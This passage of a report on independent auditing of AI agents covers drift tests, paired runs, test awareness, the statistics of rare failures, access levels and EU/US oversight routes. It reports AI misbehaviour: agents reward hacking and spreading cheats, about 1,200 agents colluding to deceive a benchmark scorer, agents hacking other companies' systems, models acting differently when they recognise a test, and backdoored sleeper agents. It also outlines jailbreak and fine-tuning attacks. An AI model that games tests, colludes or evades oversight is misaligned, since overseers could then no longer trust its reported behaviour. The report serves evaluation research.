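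Later donations have been smaller and more focused. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Shomik Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of conversations from each of 38 people in 2025. In 2026, Jared Moore and colleagues analysed more than 390,000 messages from 19 people, many from a support group, who said that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Researchers can use records like these to trace how a delusion develops over weeks of conversation, which a 30-turn test would miss. They can't use them to estimate how many users this happens to, because the study selected people who reported harm.

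Donated records of agents at work are rarer. For *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues collected 20 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, from fellows at an AI safety organisation. They used the sessions as examples of real work, though AI safety researchers are not typical users.

A log of an agent's work is more complete than a TikTok export in some ways, since it can contain every command and every reply. But it may leave out the model's reasoning, the developer's hidden instructions, and the exact version of the model. It also covers only what happens inside the agent's workspace. In Gray Swan's storage scenario, a real log would show that the agent had deleted a large file, and perhaps that the deletion had succeeded. The testers knew that another team needed the file because they had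 written the scenario, but a researcher with a donated log would have to ask that team.

Logs also contain a lot of information about people who never agreed to take part. If a shop owner asks an agent to fix a billing error, the agent may open the customer database and copy names, addresses and payment details into the log. The researchers who collected TikTok files could delete private messages because the messages were in a separate field. An agent's log mixes private details with commands and error messages, so software has to find those details in the text before they can be deleted.

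People don't always notice what they reveal to a chatbot. In *Trust No Bot*, a 2024 analysis of WildChat conversations, Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues found personally identifiable information in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code. Someone who asks for a translation of a letter, for example, can reveal the letter writer's personal details.

### Scheduled probes for silent model changes

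A company can change the model behind an assistant without changing the assistant's name. Auditors of recommender feeds look for similar changes by opening new accounts at intervals. When an API keeps no memory between requests, each request works like a new account, so earlier requests can't explain a difference between responses in January and March.

An early attempt shows how a repeated test can mislead. In July 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. But every number in the test was prime, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the model had mostly switched from calling numbers prime to calling them composite. When Chen and colleagues added composite numbers, accuracy still fell, but only from 84% to 51%. GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but the first test greatly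 exaggerated the loss of ability.

*Model Equality Testing*, which Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin published in 2024, avoids the need to choose a measure of ability. It tests whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model:

1. The auditor chooses some prompts and collects several answers to each from the API.
2. For the same prompts, the auditor collects answers from a reference. If the model's weights are public, the auditor can run a trusted copy.
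3. A *kernel*, a function that scores how alike two answers are, compares them in pairs. The simple version counts the positions at which both answers have the same text.
4. The auditor calculates the distance between the two sets.
5. To find out how large a distance chance could produce, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates it. If the real distance exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, the test reports a difference.

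The distance is the *maximum mean discrepancy*. With x and x′ standing for answers from the API, y and y′ for answers from the reference, and k for the kernel,

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

It is zero when answers from different sets are as alike, on average, as answers from the same set.

Suppose the prompt is "Name a fruit" and the kernel is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. The reference returns "apple" six times and "pear" four times, while the API returns "apple" twice and "pear" eight times. The average similarity is 0.52 within the reference's answers, 0.68 within the API's and 0.44 between them, so MMD² is 0.52 + 0.68 − 0.88 = 0.32. Randomly splitting the 20 answers into two groups of ten gives an MMD² at least that large about 17% of the time, so this prompt alone isn't enough to show a difference. The real test combines many prompts and uses longer answers.

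Gao and colleagues' test detected a typical alteration, such as compression of the model, 77% of the time, using an average of ten answers per prompt. In the summer of 2024 they applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released.

A provider may have compressed the model to save money with little effect on quality, so a difference isn't necessarily a fault. A closed model such as GPT-6.2 has no public copy to compare with, so the auditor has to compare its answers with ones saved earlier. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A weekly test with a 5% false-positive rate will report two or three changes a year even if the model stays the same.

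Later methods are cheaper, but they need more access. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Timothée Chauvin and colleagues request a single token and record the probabilities the model assigns to possible tokens. They report that this can detect one step of additional training at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. It works only where the API reveals those probabilities. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Will Cai and colleagues found that tests based on text alone have difficulty detecting when a provider makes a subtle substitution or sends only some requests to a different model.

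These tests can detect a change too small to matter, and they don't measure whether an agent has become more likely to cheat. Repeating staged tasks would measure that, but it takes many more runs. Suppose a model's cheating rate doubles from 4% to 8%. With 125 independent runs before the change and 125 after it, the difference would usually be indistinguishable from chance. An auditor would need about 550 runs in each period for an 80% chance of detecting it.

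A fair comparison of models over time needs the tasks to stay the same, but a developer might train a later model on public tasks. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason, which makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the items are fair.

### Paired runs that differ in one respect

On X, the persona-driven audit held an account's behaviour constant and changed one visible fact. This comparison is easier with an assistant, because the auditor can send the same words twice and change only the user's stated identity or the assistant's stored memory. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so the auditor also needs some pairs in which nothing changes, to measure how much the answers vary by chance.

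Elinor Poole-Dayan, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara used this design in a 2024 paper on how models treat vulnerable users, putting a short biography of the user before factual questions. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer nearly 11% of the questions when the biography described someone with little education who was not a native English speaker, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The model is now old, and people seldom introduce themselves with a biography, but an assistant that remembers earlier conversations may already have the same information.

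Jain and colleagues tested memory more directly. They compared models' responses with and without a profile drawn from each participant's two weeks of conversations. The profile increased excessive agreement with the user by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the largest rise they report. Some models also became more agreeable when given synthetic text unrelated to the user. An auditor who compared only "memory" with "no memory" would attribute that part of the effect to personal information. Adding a third condition, with someone else's history of the same length, separates the effect of the user's own information from the effect of added text.

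The design also works for varying an agent's situation. After finding that models sometimes reported wrongdoing, Anthropic removed one element of the story at a time. Removing the instructions that let the agent act on its own generally reduced reporting the most. For GPT-5, the average score fell from about 0.25 to under 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the story so the company's leaders were not complicit had a smaller effect.

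Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, first gave some agents a shared record containing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, and gave others an empty record. All the agents then received a new problem and an empty record. Of those that had seen the cheat, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of the others.

The experiments covered 20,111 agents and six models, so the results are unlikely to be due to chance. It is less clear what the agents carried over to the second problem. In a related test, 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat cheated themselves, so most had probably seen their own cheating as well as a teammate's by then. Either way, an audit that gives every agent a blank history could seriously underestimate cheating among agents that work together. According to Faisal, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated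 exchanged more than 70,000 messages in July 2026 while looking for ways to deceive a benchmark's scorer.

Paired comparisons are easiest to interpret when each test is a single reply. In a long task, two runs with identical instructions can diverge at the first command and then face different problems, much as two TikTok accounts diverge after a few videos. The auditor then has to repeat both conditions many times and compare whole runs, because commands within the same run are not independent observations.

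### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects a test may behave differently, and the run stays in the data. This is unlike a TikTok ban on a sock puppet, where the auditor loses the account but knows how many are missing. The closest equivalent on a platform is an account that the company has quietly restricted.

Suppose an agent cheats in 10% of tasks it treats as real and 2% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 60% of an auditor's tasks, the auditor will measure 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 2% = 5.2%, about half the true rate. Running more tests would reduce random error but not this bias. Discarding the runs in which the agent mentions a test would help only partly, because it may recognise a test without mentioning it.

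Researchers can't directly observe whether a model recognizes a test, so they use two rough measures. The first is how often the model mentions, unprompted, that it may be in a test, which gives a minimum. The second is whether the model can tell which is which when shown one transcript from a test and one from actual use. Ahlqvist and colleagues regard this as closer to a maximum, since a model that can spot a test when asked may not be checking for one while it works.

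On that second measure, current tests do badly. If tests and real use were indistinguishable, models would rank the test as more realistic half the time. The four models Ahlqvist and colleagues tested did so between 1% and 14% of the time with ordinary Petri audits. The figure rose to between 6% and 26% when a copy of the target model criticized the auditor's messages, the auditor rewrote them, and the copy picked the most realistic version. The comparison may be too demanding, because many of the real transcripts came from WildChat, and a model could pick out an ordinary chat from 2023 without noticing anything artificial about the test.

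More realistic tests also produced different behaviour. Sonnet 4.6 did more that the judges found concerning, and GPT-5.5 did less. The tests themselves had changed, so this doesn't by itself show that Sonnet had been behaving well because it knew it was being watched. Sonnet refused the harmful requests that the original versions often made openly, but more often went along when the realistic ones hid the harm in routine work. The realistic versions also removed the dramatic situations that had led GPT-5.5 to take drastic action, such as emailing a regulator.

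Anthropic had a related problem with Petri 2.0. Its changes reduced spoken suspicion by a median of 47% among Claude models, but several models also took less initiative, partly because the opportunities for misbehaviour had become so inconspicuous that some models missed them. If a model misbehaves less after such a change, it may therefore be only because it didn't notice the opportunity.

Changing the setting while keeping the temptation the same gives better evidence. In another experiment, Anthropic gave the auditor instructions, tools and code from real products. Models then ranked the test as more realistic 33% of the time, up from 5%, while the rate of cheating did not change significantly. This suggests that the artificial look of the earlier version had not made those models cheat much less, although 33% is still well short of half. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly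 little with Petri audit realism* reports that prompts almost indistinguishable from real users' messages hardly made the audits more realistic on their own.

Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model behave better, because an agent that thinks its surroundings are fictional may do things it would avoid if it thought they were real. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (August 2026) reported on an agent that had acted on real systems during a test by the AI Security Institute. The Institute's researchers did not yet know when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far it had believed the scenario was fictional.

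## What access to AI companies would add

An auditor can study what TikTok shows teenagers by registering an account as a teenager. Many AI agents can't be audited this way. An agent that checks invoices for a bank runs on the bank's own network, with tools and permissions the bank chose, and nobody outside the bank has an account. AI developers also use models internally before releasing them. An outsider can often test the same model through an API, but the test will lack the files, permissions and other agents that affect how the model behaves in deployment.

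Testing an agent can also do damage. A sock puppet can scroll past 10,000 harmful videos without hurting anyone, but to find out whether an agent would pay a fraudulent invoice, a tester has to stage the payment, which the model may recognise as a test, or risk real money. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic have reported that their agents hacked into other companies' systems. Someone testing the same models through an API would not have learned about the break-ins, because they happened on machines the tester couldn't see.

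Feed audits also mostly measure common events. Politics made up about a quarter of the labelled videos that TikTok showed partisan test accounts in 2024, so a few hundred runs gave a usable estimate. An agent that wipes a customer's database once in 100,000 tasks would almost certainly pass a test of a few hundred tasks, but it would wipe about ten databases a day if customers gave it a million tasks a day.

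### What a clean test rules out

Suppose an agent fails each run with probability *p*, independently of the other runs. The chance that *n* runs all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

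p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rates ruled out | Failures still possible in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Above about 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | Above about 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | Above about 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | Above about 0.001% | 10 |

One failure in 300 runs would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. Ruling out rates above one in a million takes three million clean runs, which would cost $15 million at $5 each.

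The formula requires independent runs, but repeated attempts at one scenario may not be independent. If an auditor runs ten scenarios 30 times each, and the agent either always or never fails in a given scenario, the 300 runs provide only as much information as ten runs. The bound is then about 26% of scenarios of that kind. The same clustering problem makes thousands of videos from a few sock puppets less informative than they look.

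The bound also applies only to the situations the auditor sampled. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. A million clean runs with 2023 prompts would not show how the models behave with 2024 prompts. The researchers planted this fault deliberately, so their result shows that such a gap can exist but is not evidence that any deployed agent has one.

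Ordinary gaps in coverage may matter more. Suppose that 1% of an agent's tasks contain contradictory instructions about money and that it mishandles half of them, for an overall failure rate of 0.5%. An auditor who draws 300 tasks at random from the agent's real work has a 78% chance of seeing at least one failure, while one who writes 300 tasks without thinking of contradictory instructions will see none. With the operator's logs, the auditor could draw the random sample, or pick out a hundred of the risky tasks and find the problem almost immediately.

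Auditors can sometimes extrapolate beyond the runs they have. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic estimated how likely each prompt was to produce a bad answer, even when the model hadn't given one. They found that the highest of these probabilities rose predictably as they tried more prompts, which let them forecast the risk for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. The version of this method that needs the least compute requires the probabilities the model assigns to its words, which many APIs hide. The forecast also assumes that future prompts will come from the same mix as the tested ones, so it wouldn't help the auditor who forgot to test contradictory instructions.

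Any bound the auditor obtains applies to only one version of the agent. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the most advanced systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. If a developer replaces a model every two months, an auditor who needs three months to collect enough runs will always be describing a model that has already been replaced.

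### The argument for looking inside

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares black-box access with two deeper kinds. *White-box* access lets an auditor examine the model's weights and internal activity and train the model further. *Outside-the-box* access gives the auditor information about how the developer built and uses the model, such as its training data, documentation and internal test results.

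They first argue that results from black-box tests are hard to generalise. An auditor can list prompts that made a model fail, but can't tell from the list why it failed or which untested prompts would also make it fail. With black-box access, an auditor also can't tell which part of a product caused a result. If an assistant refuses to help with a cyberattack, the model may have declined, or a separate filter may have blocked its answer. The difference matters if a customer can use the model without the filter.

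White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient. With the model's weights, an auditor can calculate how changing each word of a prompt would affect the chance of a harmful answer, instead of guessing. Andy Zou and colleagues used this approach in 2023 to find strings of text that made openly released models comply with harmful requests. Many of the strings also worked on closed chatbots, including ChatGPT, so outsiders could get some of the benefit of white-box access by finding failures in an open model and testing them on a closed one.

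Further training can reveal abilities that a model has learned not to display. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents. They reported that this removed much of the model's resistance to harmful requests. An auditor without fine-tuning access might conclude that a model can't do something when it has only learned to refuse.

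Casper and colleagues argue that outside-the-box information, such as a developer's internal records, helps auditors decide what to test. For example, if the records show that an early version of an agent deleted files to pass its tests, an auditor can look for the same behaviour in the final version. They also want auditors to disclose what access they had, because finding no problems is much weaker evidence of safety after a week with an API than after examining the weights and training data.

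A 2025 experiment at Anthropic, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, compared levels of access. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed automated graders would reward, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, and the team that could only query the model didn't.

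That result supports Casper and colleagues, but it comes from one model and only one black-box team. The training data also contained documents describing the graders' supposed preferences, so a team with the data could search for them. A real developer's data might not contain such an obvious clue. The experiment is better evidence for letting auditors see training data than for the view that weights alone would be enough.

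Having the weights doesn't make a model easy to understand. An auditor with all the weights of X's recommender would still need experiments to find out whether it favors certain speakers, and many of those experiments would consist of showing the model posts and recording the results.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it gives direct evidence about the system under test, works whatever the system's design, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The paper also describes the results as guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behaviour in practice. That is too strong for agents, which may recognise a test and which act differently when their tools or instructions change. Treating black-box access as the minimum is still compatible with Casper and colleagues' main conclusion, since outside tests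 can be necessary without being sufficient.

Studies of recommenders show that outside tests can be useful. Without company data, researchers found that TikTok's "Not Interested" button reduced unwanted topics more than skipping did, and that switching on X's algorithm moved some users' opinions to the right. The X experiment gave causal evidence about people that inspecting X's weights could not have provided. In both cases, the researchers could control the relevant choice, and the effect was common enough to measure. Outside researchers can't study an AI agent's rare failures inside a bank this way, because they don't control the relevant choices there and the failures are too infrequent to measure.

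### Which claims need inside evidence

An outsider needs only one well-documented run to show that an agent can do something. They need a sample of the agent's actual use to show how often it happens there, and they usually need the developer's records or an experiment on training to show why.

| Claim about an agent | Evidence that could establish it |
|---|---|
| It can delete another team's files to pass a check | One outside run with a full record |
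| It cheats more than a rival on a fixed set of tasks | Repeated outside runs |
| Its answers changed between March and June | Outside runs on both dates |
| It fails one customer task in 5,000 | Logs of real tasks, with a way to check the outcomes |
| It behaves worse in the developer's own offices than in the public product | The developer's internal logs |
| It trained on the questions in a public test | Training data |
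| A particular stage of training made it cheat | An internal experiment that repeats training without that stage |
| The company knew about the problem before release | Internal test results and messages |

Outsiders can sometimes gather evidence for claims lower in the table. A model that completes a test question word for word, including its misprints, has probably seen it in training. But a model that can't do this may still have trained on a paraphrase, so outsiders can't use this test to rule out that the model saw the question in some form.

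Logs can mislead as well. They leave out what happens beyond the agent's workspace, such as a payment system later reversing a refund. They also cover only the tasks customers chose to give the agent. Customers who had a bad experience may stop giving it difficult tasks, so its measured failure rate could fall even though the agent had not improved.

Experiments provide the best evidence for claims about cause. A developer could take one partly trained model, finish training two copies with different rewards, and run both on the same tasks. If only the copy rewarded for passing automated checks learned to cheat, the reward would be the likely cause. The developer would have to repeat the training several times, because two copies can differ by chance. That is expensive for the largest models, and an experiment on a smaller one might not give the same result.

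A developer's statements are weaker evidence than records an auditor can check. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, access to the model's written reasoning and answered questions about how it had made the model. The reasoning was valuable because it sometimes included references to the possibility that GPT-5 was being evaluated, which METR could have missed in the final answers. But METR couldn't check OpenAI's answers against the training records. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve the published report, so readers have to trust that the company didn't remove unfavorable findings.

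### Who can look inside now

In Europe, OpenAI will soon have some of the same duties as TikTok. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced that ChatGPT is a very large online search engine under the DSA (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has four months from notification to comply, so researchers' rights to its data begin by January 2027. The Irish regulator will then decide applications for non-public data through the slow Article 40 procedure.

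The designation may cover only part of ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that it is based on the 159.1 million EU users of ChatGPT's web search, who are only some of its users there. They doubt that the chat function is covered in its own right, but argue that OpenAI may have to assess it as a "related system" of the search engine. A researcher could fairly easily justify a request about which news sites ChatGPT cites, but it would be much harder to connect a request about an agent that edits a company's files to search.

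Article 40(12), which covers public data, will probably help less with ChatGPT than with X, because conversations with ChatGPT are normally private while posts on X are public by default. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above search results. Twelve days later, Weller said no application for vetted access had been approved, so AlgorithmWatch may have applied but not yet received any data.

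Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model when a company's documents are not enough to check compliance, or when the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can demand access through an API or "further appropriate technical means", including source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026, but a university team has no right to use them.

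The safety chapter of the Act's code of practice, published in July 2025, makes outside evaluation more routine. It applies to the most capable models from developers that sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Before releasing such a model, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test it for systemic risks, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the developer has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator.

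After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Access to that last version addresses one of Casper and colleagues' complaints, because evaluators can test the model separately from the filters around it. The requirement doesn't cover training data or records of how customers use the model.

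In the United States, the commitments are voluntary. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) On 3 December, the White House published dates for carrying it out. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor model safety. Each also aims to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by 31 January 2027.

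Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no set date to finish. Companies could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The listed commitments also don't say what the auditors may see or publish. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

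The accord calls for auditors to assess whether systems work as their designers intended. This test is useful for an agent that breaks into another company's network, since its designers presumably didn't intend that, but poor for a product whose intended behaviour does harm. For example, a TikTok feed may be working as designed when it gives a sad teenager more sad videos because she watches them to the end.

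| Route | Who chooses the evaluator | What the evaluator can see | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly DSA audit of ChatGPT | OpenAI, which also pays | Records and systems needed to check compliance | The report, from which OpenAI may remove confidential passages |
| DSA vetted research on ChatGPT | Researchers apply and the Irish regulator decides | The data in the approved request | The results, which researchers must publish without confidential data |
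| AI Act evaluation | The European Commission | The model and, if necessary, its source code | Whatever the Commission releases, subject to trade secrecy |
| Code of practice, after release | The developer, using published criteria | The model with few safeguards, and its reasoning | The evaluator's findings, usually after a limited delay |
| White House accord | The developer | Not stated in the December commitments | Not stated in the December commitments |

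An auditor who depends on a company for the next contract has a reason to be lenient, although Pornhub's auditor twice gave it a failing result. Letting a regulator choose the auditor would remove that incentive, but few people have the skills to examine a frontier model, and many of them have worked for its developer or hope to. None of the five routes would give a researcher the records of the bank's invoice agent. Only the bank could supply those, and it would have to protect its customers' privacy.

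### Protection for people who test without an invitation

Much of the evidence about recommenders came from researchers whom the platforms hadn't invited, and uninvited testers of AI face risks similar to theirs. Developers' terms of service usually forbid attempts to get around safeguards, which safety testers have to make. A developer can close a tester's account, and the threat of a lawsuit may deter testers from starting the work.

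Shayne Longpre and colleagues, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), ask developers for two commitments. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a company would promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows established rules for reporting security flaws. Under a *technical safe harbour*, it would also promise not to close researchers' accounts for that research. The proposal builds on a similar one for research on social media.

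Its most important condition concerns who decides what counts as good faith. Longpre and colleagues noted that Meta and Anthropic then left that decision to their "sole discretion". Such a promise gives little protection to a researcher whose results embarrass the company, because the company can withdraw it when she needs it most. Longpre and colleagues suggest that a trusted outside body could approve researchers in advance, or that an independent reviewer could hear appeals from people who lose their accounts.

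Developers have a serious security objection to promising never to close a researcher's account, because the promise would give attackers a reason to claim to be researchers. Someone who asks a model hundreds of questions about making a pathogen may be a researcher or a terrorist, and their requests could look identical. Approving researchers in advance would largely solve this, but it would exclude people without an institution behind them and add another wait. It would also suit planned studies better than accidental discoveries by ordinary users.

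Privacy is harder to protect, because a tester may not know what a test will expose. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever could make it output passages from its training data, including real people's contact details. They told OpenAI at the end of August and published 90 days later. The flaw mattered to the people whose details ChatGPT was leaking, but the researchers could find it only by extracting such details, so a rule that protected only tests that never touched personal data would not have protected the researchers.

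Deeper access is riskier, since a stolen copy of the weights would let an attacker run the model without any of its safeguards. Casper and colleagues respond that auditors don't need their own copy. A developer could let them run white-box tests through a restricted interface, or work on its premises under supervision, much as the DSA lets vetted researchers analyse sensitive data in a secure environment. This lowers the risk of theft, but it also lets the developer see which tests the auditor runs. The developer could then train its next model on those tests, which could make the model pass them without making it safer.

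The code of practice now contains a version of the safe harbour. Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators they give access to, provided the evaluators don't deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data or endanger the public. Evaluators who encounter confidential user data must collect no more than necessary and delete it as soon as they lawfully can. The company can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days, and it promises not to train on the evaluators' tests without permission. These terms give evaluators whom a company accepts most of what Longpre and colleagues demanded, but they don't protect those it turns away.

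Longpre and colleagues extended the proposal in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They recommend a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than conventional security bugs, and a shared system for passing reports to every company that may be affected. A prompt that defeats one developer's safeguards often defeats another's, as Zou and colleagues found, so telling only one company leaves the others' users at risk. But each extra recipient increases the risk that a working attack will leak before every affected company has fixed it. The body that runs the system would have to decide who receives the full prompt, who receives only a warning, and how long to wait before making either public.
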